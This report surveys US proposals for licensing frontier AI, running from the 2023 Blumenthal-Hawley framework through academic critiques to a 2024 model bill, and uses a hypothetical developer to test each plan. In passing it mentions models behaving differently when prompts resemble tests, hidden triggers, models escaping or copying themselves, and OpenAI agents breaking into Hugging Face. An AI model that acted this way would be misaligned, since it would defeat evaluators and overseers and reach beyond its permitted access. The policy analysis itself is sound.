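Interviews matter because a company can write a risk-management program in a week and then not follow it. Its engineers know whether anyone follows the program and which alarms their managers ignored. If Larkfield chooses whom the auditor interviews, the auditor will probably meet the people who wrote the program.

Finally, an audit needs a standard. Without one, an auditor can describe what Larkfield does but has no basis for failing it, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. A company that lost its license could also reasonably argue that nobody had told it what to do.

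A one-page outline cannot settle all of this, and Blumenthal said he and Hawley had circulated it to invite criticism. But developers are likely to resist entry, interviews and access to weights more than any other agency request, so these points would have been among the hardest to negotiate in a bill.

### The hearing of September 12

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal asked whether the licensing regime and oversight body would be sufficient, and what powers the body would need. Smith answered that licensing was indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest applications but could not address everything. He also wanted existing agencies to learn to assess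 AI, so that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve drugs. None of the witnesses listed the powers the new body should have.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling it or using it, which the framework had left open. Smith replied that it should mostly be "a license to deploy". The developer would need it before offering the model to other companies, much as Boeing needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify an aircraft before an airline can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends, so that officials could follow the work.

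Under Smith's plan, Larkfield could therefore train its model without permission but would have to notify officials. They would know when to look, but the notice alone would not entitle them to see anything. Smith's written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), went further, suggesting that licensees might have to assess risks during development, pass several checkpoints, share information with the regulator and monitor their models after release. Both company and outside experts would do the testing.

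Smith also added detail to Microsoft's earlier proposal to license data centers. Operators would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, know who their customers were, and be able to stop AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed facilities. These rules would give a regulator a stronger reason to visit the building where Larkfield's weights are stored, but he did not propose a right of entry.

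For the missing audit standard, Smith pointed to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He thought it could inform the practices that companies disclose, and he suggested starting with federal contractors, who would attest that they had adopted standards based on it. An auditor would then have a definite claim to check, but a company's own attestation is weak evidence until someone checks it.

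Dally thought regulators could control how people deploy models but would struggle to control who creates them. He argued that developers blocked in the United States would train their models elsewhere, and that the parameters of even very large models fit on a large USB drive. He favored licensing based on the consequences of failure, with strict rules for a model that chooses medical procedures and few for one that controls a building's temperature. His employer, NVIDIA, sells chips to model developers, so it had an interest in regulation that focused on deployment.

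The USB drive is an awkward example for Dally's case. Ossoff had just asked how anyone could police a dangerous model once it is on an offline device. If officials cannot see it there, their best chance to act is earlier, when a large training run needs a data center and the weights are on one company's servers. Dally's warning about foreign developers is more persuasive, since American inspectors have no authority over them. But it is a stronger reason for agreements with other governments, which Smith and Hartzog also wanted, than for ignoring training in the United States.

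Smith himself raised a different difficulty. He imagined an academic who builds an open model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on size would miss that model, but a license that covered every such project could become so burdensome that only big companies would get one. He called this one of the hard questions and did not claim to have solved it.

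Hartzog was the most skeptical about audits. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary "half measures", which industry had turned into box-checking exercises while its business stayed the same. Hartzog (2023), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's list of the limits of transparency, including that seeing inside a system does not bring the power to govern it and that a company can hide damaging information by releasing too much. An inspector with access to all of Larkfield's training logs could face this problem.

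Hartzog proposed substantive law: duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, liability for harmful design, and bans on the worst practices. His approach differed most clearly from the framework on facial recognition, which the senators gave as an example of something to license. He told Senator Marsha Blackburn that it was fundamentally dangerous and that he had argued for prohibiting it.

Hartzog was right that an audit cannot substitute for a rule. *Against AI Half Measures* (2025) made the related argument that legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds give organizations a real incentive to behave accountably. But somebody also has to find out when a company breaks a rule, and a breach may have no visible victim if the company never offers its model to the public. The argument for audits is stronger in such cases than his phrase suggests. He also worried that an attempt to track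 the entire chain of AI development would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

Senator John Kennedy said his colleagues could not yet write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and would more likely take baby steps. As one such step, he and Senator Brian Schatz proposed a bill to tell consumers when content came from AI and who owned the system.

### The Center for AI Policy and CSET

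Two Washington organizations responded by asking for more detail on what a regulator would examine. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that thought runaway AI could cause a catastrophe within three to ten years, endorsed the licensing regime in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It asked Congress to write specific criteria for which systems need a license and to let the oversight body adjust them as algorithms improved. If algorithms became twice as efficient, Larkfield could train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, half its planned total, and a fixed compute threshold would not account for the improvement.

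The Center for AI Policy also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or autonomous transportation. This could exempt facial recognition models, which are unlikely to cause a catastrophe but which the senators had named in the framework's second group of licensees. The center's concern was mass casualties, while the senators were also worried about civil rights.

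To address a security gap in the four programs, the group wanted the licensing body to evaluate which parts of a model a developer intends to share, with whom, and how the developer prevents unauthorized access. Developers would also supply analyses of their model's ability to write malware, design bioweapons, copy itself and deceive. This would give officials better information, but they would still be relying on the company's own findings.

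The center's proposal to register transfers of high-performance chips would let officials check the number of chips on Larkfield's application against an independent source. The registry would not show what the company did with the chips, and it would reveal less if Larkfield rented them from a cloud provider.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the government must define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm it wants firms to address before it can license them properly. For example, the framework requires companies to report adverse incidents but does not define the term. CSET offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms from AI systems, as a starting point. Past incidents would help a drafter describe familiar failures, such as a biased screening tool, more than the dangerous capabilities that the Center for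 AI Policy had in mind.

### What became of the framework

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. The year ended without a bill to create the licensing body. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The framework was an outline without statutory text, so Congress could not have voted on it.

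The subcommittee continued its hearings, and the witnesses on September 17, 2024 included former employees of OpenAI and Google, and Helen Toner of CSET. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill together that named code, training data and weights, which their framework had left out.

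## Academic proposals and the argument over feasibility

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 researchers, described many of the inspection powers missing from the outline that Blumenthal and Hawley published two months later. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and policy institutes. Two legal scholars and a British research institute published licensing schemes before the end of 2023. Critics replied that governments lacked the tests and staff to run such a scheme and could not stop people from evading it.

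### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models differ from ordinary products because dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and others may soon copy or steal them. A regulator who waits for the finished product may be too late, so the paper calls for rules that cover development as well.

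Their scheme needs safety standards, which companies, academics and consumer representatives would help write and legislators could later make binding. It also needs "regulatory visibility", for which a regulator could order companies to report information, audit them directly or through third parties, and protect whistleblowers. Finally, it needs a way to enforce the standards, with options ranging from voluntary certificates through fines to licensing.

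The paper gives inspection powers to a supervisory authority, which could exist without licensing. The authority might need legal power to demand information for an investigation, inspect a company's sites, and require audits against established safety frameworks. An official who doubted Larkfield's chip count could then check it at the data center. The authority could also publicize violations, fine the company, or shut it out of the market.

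A license would take effect earlier than a fine. Anderljung and colleagues compare a license to release a model with drug approval, but they suggest licensing development as well, partly because a model can be stolen before release. One precedent they cite for licensing development is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register, assess security risks and submit to inspections. This is a closer parallel than drug approval, since the pathogens are dangerous whether or not anyone sells them. The case for licensing development has looked stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before a final model existed.

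They also set conditions for outside testing. Testers need experience with the latest models, enough money and time, and access to the features that customers would have. They should publish their results or send them to a regulator, and they should be able to check a proposed update before the company makes it. This access is close to black-box access, which is weak at finding hidden triggers. The proposal also warns that a shallow audit can give false assurance.

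The paper acknowledges many of the objections to its own proposals. It warns that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens disproportionate to the risk, and that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. It also warns that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that a government could abuse its control over who develops AI. It concedes that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law. It recommends that regulators collect only clearly necessary information and limit how long they keep it. Those limits would reduce the damage from a leak, but an agency that had deleted the transcripts of Larkfield's last tests could not compare them with the next ones.

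### The burden of justification

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) deals mostly with European law, and less with catastrophe than with software that discriminates, manipulates people or makes wrong decisions about them. It proposes making high-risk AI unlawful until its developer has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and open to correction.

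Some academic proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, partly because it holds the evidence. Regulators usually discover only the abuses that surface, and companies often have far more resources than their regulators. Lawsuits can take years, and a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Requiring proof before sale, as the 1938 drug law did, also means that any delay hurts the company instead of the public.

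Regulators can also cause harm by acting late. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were warranted, but many users had come to depend on the products and were distressed to lose them. Once millions of people have adopted an unlawful product, a regulator may hurt some of them whether or not it acts.

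The main record in their scheme would be a written justification, which a public authority would evaluate before allowing sales. The authority would publish the justification or a summary of it and periodically reconsider the risks. Licensing would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and license fees would fund the regulators.

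A burden of proof decides cases where the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody knows how to show that a chatbot is not manipulative, either no developer can meet the burden or the agency will accept something weaker than proof. Malgieri and Pasquale also define high risk largely by use, following the European Union's draft AI Act, which covered products such as medical devices and activities such as hiring and policing. A company that built a hiring tool on Larkfield's model would clearly need a license, but Larkfield might not.

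A year before Altman testified, *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed a presumption that high-risk AI is unlawful. This weakens the suspicion that licensing was the industry's idea.

### Powers borrowed from medicines regulation

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) after interviewing 20 experts and studying how the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices. The FDA can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will. It has a legal right to information such as trial results and patient data, and it approves the protocol for a test before the company runs it. Companies must report failures to a central registry, and they must pass "approval gates" before trying a product on people and again before selling it.

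Stein and Dunlop would require regulatory approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, because a fault in one can spread to all of those products. In critical or high-risk areas, the finished application would also need approval. The developer would have to notify the regulator of its training run, document its model and training data, and undergo an outside audit before approval. After release, the developer and the companies building on its model would report incidents, including near misses. The regulator could compel developers and the websites that host models to suspend a harmful one.

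The most useful power on their list may be to make a company generate evidence. A demand for documents can only produce what Larkfield has already written down. If Larkfield never tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks, it has no results to hand over, but a regulator with this power could order it to run the test.

The institute would also give evaluators and civil society groups "structured access", meaning controlled access to a model and related components. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to examine the critical safety evidence themselves, with support from third parties. They argue that, across industries, third-party evaluations have consistently been better than those done by a company or its business partners.

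The study acknowledges that the FDA judges most products in a narrow context, that compliance costs could favor large companies, and that the agency sometimes relies on industry expertise. It does not cover the political economy of the FDA, so it is a better guide to which powers Congress might copy than to whether an agency would use them.

| Proposal | Who would look | Records | The model | Premises |
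|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | A supervisory authority, auditors and outside testers | Whatever an investigation needs, and reports of serious accidents | Testing under realistic conditions of use | Site investigations |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | A licensing authority, with the public seeing at least a summary | A justification statement | None from the statement itself, though audits could supply evidence | None from the statement itself |
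| Ada Lovelace Institute | A regulator, third-party auditors and civil society groups | Notice of large training runs, documentation of models and data, incident reports | Structured access, and tests that the regulator can order | "Strong powers to investigate", with the FDA's inspections as the model |

### The Stanford critique

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and find practical problems with all four. They ask whether anyone could comply with a rule, and whether complying would reduce the harm it targets at a reasonable cost.

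Guha and colleagues compare the alarm over AI with the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when a researcher announced a synthetic life form, prompting a congressional hearing and fears of home-made bioweapons. Those fears had not come true by the time the paper appeared. In 2023 a widely reported exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could point students toward pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggest that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials.

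The comparison is a useful check on the MIT exercise, but it covers an early version of ChatGPT and cannot show how much later models help. Anderljung and colleagues use the same test in principle, counting a capability as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would otherwise be. The disagreement is about how soon models will meet that threshold for danger.

Disclosure fails when a law requires information that nobody can produce. For example, some proposals would require developers to mark AI-generated output with a hidden signal, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text.

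Guha and colleagues see some value in registration. If Larkfield had to register its tests in advance, including the data and the scoring method, it could not choose flattering ones afterward. But much of what outsiders know about large models comes from academic and open-source work, which burdensome registration would slow down. Registration can also turn into licensing. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it evaluates each one before approving it. Guha and colleagues read the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as requiring registration for development and a license for deployment. That reading would answer Ossoff's question about which activity the license covers, although the senators' text is less clear.

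Auditors need two kinds of standards. In American accounting, one body writes the rules on how companies report their finances, such as when to count revenue, and another writes the rules on how auditors check those reports. An AI auditor would likewise need rules on what a developer must report and how to verify it. Independence is another difficulty. In finance, an independent auditor takes no money from the company except the audit fee, and a public inspector takes none.

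### No agreed test of safety

Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator could define a standard for a general-purpose model in advance. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars are driven and can imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and its developer may not know all its uses when it finishes training. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, similarly argues that FDA-style approval best fits finished applications, and that listing a base model's possible harms beforehand may be intractable.

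Carpenter (2024) adds that regulators would have trouble defining the product they were approving, and that the uncertainty about AI's harms may be too deep for anyone to assign probabilities. Russell had described the same problem to the senators when he compared language models with nuclear reactors. Anderljung and colleagues had also written in 2023 that no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods yet existed.

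One reply is that much of a license need not depend on such a test. An inspector can check whether Larkfield restricts who can copy its weights, records incidents and assesses risks before training, without knowing whether the model is safe. The agency could also test for a few specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, instead of certifying the model as a whole.

Another reply is to follow the FDA, which agrees on a separate protocol for each product. Larkfield could then propose its own tests, and the agency could reject weak ones before seeing any results.

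The history Guha and colleagues tell also supports acting before a standard exists. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American regulators did not require them of public companies until after the 1929 crash, and the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a body to write accounting standards only later, in 1938 or 1939.

New York City had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It planned to begin enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring tools in January 2023, but postponed enforcement twice because so many people asked what an audit had to contain. In April the city published a rule specifying the measurements, although disagreement over the details continued. Guha and colleagues treat this as a warning, but the episode also shows that a legal duty can push a government to write a standard within months, at least for a narrow question.

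*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests existing law as another source of standards. Developers would test whether their systems comply with the law, and institutions might require them to show satisfactory results before and after deployment. Legislators have already settled much of what the law forbids, so an agency would not have to invent the whole standard, but it would have to decide which country's law applies and how often a model may fail. Existing law also barely covers some frontier dangers, such as a model that copies itself.

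Evaluators have tested many more models since 2023, and a license could now draw on their methods. But ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute, which had wanted approval gates, later found that evaluations could not establish safety on their own. Apollo Research has also raised the concern that models may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test, which makes a pass harder to interpret. These problems weaken the case for a license that certifies a model as safe, but not the case for one that lets officials inspect security and records.

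### Staff and workload

A licensing agency needs people who can define the criteria, judge applications, notice violations and revoke licenses. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough of them. They also doubt that one new agency could match the knowledge of existing regulators, such as the FDA in medicine, without duplicating their work.

The FDA is their best example because it already licenses AI, and had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024. Annual approvals rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. The FDA's median review time for ordinary new drugs was 10.1 months in 2018, down from 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992, although researchers suspect that it now relies on weaker evidence. A 10-month review would take more than twice as long as Larkfield's 116 days of training.

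There are far fewer frontier models than medical devices, so the agency would have a lighter workload if the threshold held. Guha and colleagues expect that workload to grow as smaller models become more capable and licenses come up for renewal.

Developers change their models often, and a change can create new weaknesses, so a licensing agency would have to decide which updates need a new license. The FDA has explored approving a plan for limited future changes together with the original product, so that the company can make them without applying again. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter reassessment about every three months and before any large update, but they admit that "large" needs a more precise definition. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), due process also requires the government to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

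More money would solve part of the staffing problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to be funded on a par with other safety regulators, such as Britain's nuclear regulator, which has about 700 staff and about £90 million a year. If ten licensed developers split a budget of that size equally, each would pay £9 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it might be a significant expense for a new company such as Larkfield. An agency that depended on ten companies for its income would also have a reason not to revoke their licenses. Funding the agency from general taxation would avoid both problems, but Congress would then control its budget.

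The claim that governments cannot build this expertise looks weaker than it did in 2023. Britain and the United States began setting up testing bodies that November, and the UK AI Security Institute has since evaluated leading models before release, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, these bodies test a few models by agreement with the developers, which is easier than judging a license application that a company has reason to contest. The evidence so far suggests that legal access and time may now limit government testers as much as skill does. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

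### Thresholds that age

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing depends on training being expensive, and that training will not stay expensive. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

If the computation needed to match Larkfield's model fell at the same rate, a rival could match it with 10^26 FLOP after 15 months, exactly the threshold, and with about 4.5 × 10^24 after seven years. Even if chips did not improve, the rival would then need about 1,100 chips of the type Larkfield used, instead of 50,000, running for 116 days. The license would still apply to Larkfield but not to new companies building equally capable models.

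The paper's other example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which its developer trained on 384 chips in 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the paper's quoted rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. The paper's estimate of less than $1 million therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range, which is reasonable because bulk buyers usually pay less. But Falcon was less capable than GPT-4, so its cost shows how cheaply a developer could train a model that trailed the frontier.

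As training became cheaper, enforcement would have to cover smaller projects. If data centers reported only customers who used 50,000 chips for months, they would report very few. A rule that covered projects of Falcon's size would also cover many ordinary businesses and researchers, and it would need foreign data centers to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan call the surveillance this would require "increasingly draconian" and conclude that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time".

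Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. Their proposal depends on powerful models continuing to need large resources. If millions of people could build dangerous models, they say, governments should put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. They also expect the definition of a frontier model to change as algorithms and defenses improve, so an agency would have to keep adjusting it, as the Center for AI Policy proposed.

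A delay of a few years may be worthwhile. DNA manufacturers could use the time to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and defenders could use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses in software. Officials who inspect the first model with a dangerous ability would also learn what to look for when cheaper copies arrive. The delay's value depends on whether governments use it, and neither paper can show that they would.

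Thresholds based on business size have a different flaw. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses only from platforms with many users and high sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, and such a threshold would have missed the company.

### Models that leak or are copied

A license binds the company that holds it, but others may obtain the company's model or build one like it. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives examples of how quickly this has happened. Meta gave researchers restricted access to LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights online. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

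Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The resulting model, Alpaca, was released within a few months of ChatGPT, but later research suggests that training on a larger model's answers does not give a smaller model the same abilities. DeepMind could match GPT-3 because it was a leading laboratory. LLaMA is the clearest warning because copying the model itself required no such expertise and lost no quality.

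These cases call for different powers. Security inspections could have made Larkfield's weights harder to steal, and they have to begin before release, when theft first becomes possible. They would not have helped with LLaMA, which Meta chose to share with researchers, although a licensing agency could have refused permission for that kind of release. No inspection would stop a well-funded rival from working out the same methods.

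Kapoor and Narayanan also say that malicious developers would ignore a license. Guha and colleagues agree that evasion would be easy, especially abroad, and note that governments have struggled to control software exports. This objection is strongest for models that a small group can train. Larkfield's training run needs 50,000 chips and a data center whose owner can see them operating, and few criminal groups have either.

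Foreign developers are harder to reach. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to models used in a country, wherever the developer is based. A company that wanted American customers would then have to comply, and the agency could demand records as a condition of sale. This condition would not affect a foreign company that publishes its weights or does not seek American customers.

Kapoor and Narayanan claim that licensing is unenforceable and that it would concentrate the industry among a few companies. Both claims can be true if honest small companies obey the law while malicious ones ignore it, which is the worst combination for safety. If nobody obeyed the law, it could not keep competitors out. The combination would be less likely under a high licensing threshold, because few small companies would need a license.

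Concentration would bring its own risks. An attacker who finds a flaw in a model used by thousands of applications can exploit them all, and an applicant could be rejected everywhere if many employers screen résumés with the same model. Guha and colleagues cite the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.141 billion, according to one study. That figure shows how much approval requirements can raise the cost of entry, but it is a poor forecast for AI because much of it reflects the expense of developing and testing drugs.

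### What the critics would do instead

Kapoor and Narayanan want a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate advanced models, but they do not explain how the group would get access to models that companies keep private. Russell's failed negotiations with a social media platform suggest that the group would need a legal right of access. The structured access that the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends would be one way to provide it.

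*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on work by Guha and colleagues, offers a fuller alternative that combines adverse event reporting with third-party audits under government oversight. The government would learn about risks and could check the industry's claims without greatly increasing its own capacity. Under this plan, Larkfield could release its model without permission, but it would have to report serious failures and open its records to an outside auditor. The plan would not let officials stop the release if the auditor found something alarming.

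The plan solves the staffing problem better than the testing problem. Private auditors can pay higher salaries than a government agency, but they also need a standard to audit against, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors would also need the same access to records, models and staff as a public inspector, and Congress would still have to grant the power to compel it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, later extended the idea with a plan for the government to license private certifiers.

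## Model legislation and licensing plans from advocacy groups, 2024 and 2025

The Center for AI Policy, which had asked Blumenthal and Hawley for more detail, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on April 9, 2024. It was a complete model bill that members of Congress could introduce whole or in part. In the group's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to address the risks fully, and that the government must be able to intervene rapidly in an emergency.

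The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill clause by clause in his newsletter post *RTFB* (2024) and broadly supported it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked it in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Both discuss permits, chip tracking and emergency powers, and they mostly agree about what the bill contains on these topics.

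### Four levels of concern

The bill sorts AI systems into tiers. In Mowshowitz's account, a low-concern system has no capability likely to pose a major security risk, and its developer has no duties. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring such a capability, for example by turning out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected. A high-concern system already has such a capability, or is at or very near the frontier of AI development, and its developer needs permits.

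The bill uses computation only to set a system's initial tier. A model that took less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run starts as low-concern, and one at or above that figure starts as medium-concern unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. The bill combines the two kinds of threshold that Altman had compared for the Senate. It uses computation to decide which developers to monitor and mainly capabilities to decide which ones need a permit, so somebody is already testing a model when it becomes dangerous enough to need one.

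Mowshowitz thought 10^24 was too low. It is 1/100 of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order and 1/200 of Larkfield's planned run of 2 × 10^26. That run would probably be high-concern from the start because it is close to the frontier.

The agency would have 12 months to define a fourth tier, extremely high-concern systems, and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. It would have to consider whether a system's design is fundamentally safe, whether there is a mathematical proof that it is robustly aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Mowshowitz expected that nobody could meet these conditions for a system in this tier. If so, the requirements would in effect ban such systems until the science improved, and the agency would decide which systems the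 ban covered when it defined the tier.

### A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose Larkfield first trains a smaller model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using 1,000 of its chips. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so the run takes about 87 days. Larkfield has no reason to think the model is dangerous, and the model starts in the medium tier.

Larkfield needs no permission at this point, but it must register its training plan in advance. It has to state who is training the model, the most computation they will use, the model's purpose, and where it will be trained, including any cloud service. It must also report the model's final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training starts, and the requirement makes more sense if the developer can supply them afterward.

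Larkfield then tests the unfinished model every month and reports the results. Suppose its best score on any listed benchmark is 55 percent on day 30 and 82 percent on day 60. The limit for each benchmark is 80 percent, so Larkfield must stop training and tell the agency. By then it has used about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over two-thirds of its compute budget. The model is now high-concern, and Larkfield cannot lawfully finish it without a permit.

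The monthly testing schedule is a weak point. The model may have crossed 80 percent on day 31, which would mean Larkfield trained a high-concern system for 29 days without knowing it. With all 50,000 of its chips, Larkfield would have finished the run in less than 42 hours, before the first monthly test was due. Testing after a set amount of computation would avoid this.

The developer also runs these tests itself, and a high score costs it money. The bill would make it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny. Mowshowitz thought this should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

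### Applying for four permits

Under the bill, a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The bill lists what the agency would consider when scoring each application.

| Permit | What it covers | What the application has to address |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specified collection of chips | Checks on customers' identity, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
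| Training | One system, with the features declared in advance | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, a plan for surprises, a limit on computation and a schedule, protection against the model escaping, detection of unauthorized access, and who will receive what information during the run |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on who has access, how dangerous the weights are |
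| Deployment | The final version of one model, for a specified set of users | Evidence of robust alignment, traceability, controls on use in countries without adequate AI safety laws, prevention of riskier later versions, monitoring and shutdown, the model's ability to replicate or to advance AI, and catastrophic risks such as bioweapons |

On day 60, Larkfield would need a hardware permit for its 1,000 chips and a training permit to resume. On a literal reading, it would also need a weights permit to keep its existing checkpoint. If it later substantially increased the number of chips or gave the model undeclared features, it would have to apply again. Mowshowitz could not tell what counts as a "feature" and thought the term might even cover additions to the software around a model.

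The training application gives officials more to check than the other applications do. Larkfield has to predict how the model's abilities will develop and plan what to do if the prediction is wrong, including a full halt and a report to the government. If Larkfield predicted a score of 60 percent on day 60 and the model scored 82 percent, officials would have a discrepancy to investigate even if no threshold existed. Larkfield also has to say who in government will receive what information during training. An agency could treat a missed report as a breach of the permit.

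For all four permits, the agency would consider the applicant's plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, along with its record of forecasting capabilities. It could also require precautions such as third-party evaluations and audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems), limits on computation, and watermarks. The agency would have to explain why it left out any precaution on the bill's list, so permits would require outside audits by default.

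### Panels, appeals and delay

The agency would assign each application at random to a panel of three human "AI Judges", assisted by private technical evaluators. The panel would have 60 days to approve or reject the application, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

Larkfield could apply for the hardware, training and weights permits together, but a deployment permit covers the final version of a model, so Larkfield would have to wait until training ends to apply for one. For the larger model, two 60-day reviews would extend the 116 days of training to 236 days before release, even without an appeal. The bill also allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline. Mowshowitz had immigration backlogs in mind and thought the bill should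 take this possibility more seriously.

An interruption would cost relatively more for the smaller model. If its 1,000 chips sat idle for 60 days, Larkfield would waste about $2.1 million at $1.44 per chip-hour, the lowest rental price that Kapoor and Narayanan quoted in 2023. The 87-day run would cost about $3 million at that price. Larkfield could use the chips for other work. A cautious company would also apply for a training permit before starting any run that might cross the threshold.

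Mowshowitz objected that the appeals protect the wrong side. He argued that criminal courts give defendants several chances because punishing an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas here the worse mistake would be to let someone train or release a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, was happier with the structure because a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to contest a decision by its head as not cautious enough. However, Robins worried that confidentiality rules could obstruct the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest.

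### Subpoenas, raids and records

Almost everything in a permit application comes from the developer, so what officials could learn independently depends on the bill's investigative powers. Chilson, a fierce critic of the bill, gives the fullest description of these powers. He says the administrator could subpoena witnesses, compel testimony, conduct raids and demand any evidence deemed relevant, even for "proactive" investigations that he regards as speculative.

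Chilson was criticizing these powers, which the Blumenthal-Hawley framework lacked. Officials could subpoena Larkfield's purchase records, visit its data center and question the engineer who ran the day-30 test. The proactive power would apply to a company that denies needing a permit. A demand for any relevant evidence would plausibly cover training logs and internal test results, and perhaps the model weights.

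FDA inspectors already investigate drug companies without prior suspicion, so the practice is less unusual than Chilson suggests. His objection is stronger when the official who can demand evidence also has wide freedom to set the rules.

Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the critique "deeply misleading" and disputed its claims about weather forecasting, open-source software and the length of the emergency powers. He did not dispute its claims about the subpoenas or the raids, which makes it somewhat more likely that Chilson described those clauses fairly, although a short letter cannot cover everything.

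Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. Mowshowitz found a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized tools, with weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars among the examples. A forecaster above the threshold might therefore only have to complete a short form, which is far less oversight than Chilson implied.

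Mowshowitz questioned whether a model's purpose should qualify it for the fast track, and would have looked at its underlying capabilities instead. The list includes image generators, which he thought could do alarming things. Robins argued that a model trained for a narrow job, such as predicting supply and demand, may acquire broad abilities because they help with the job. An official who relied on the two-page form would not notice those abilities.

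### Chips, criminal penalties and emergencies

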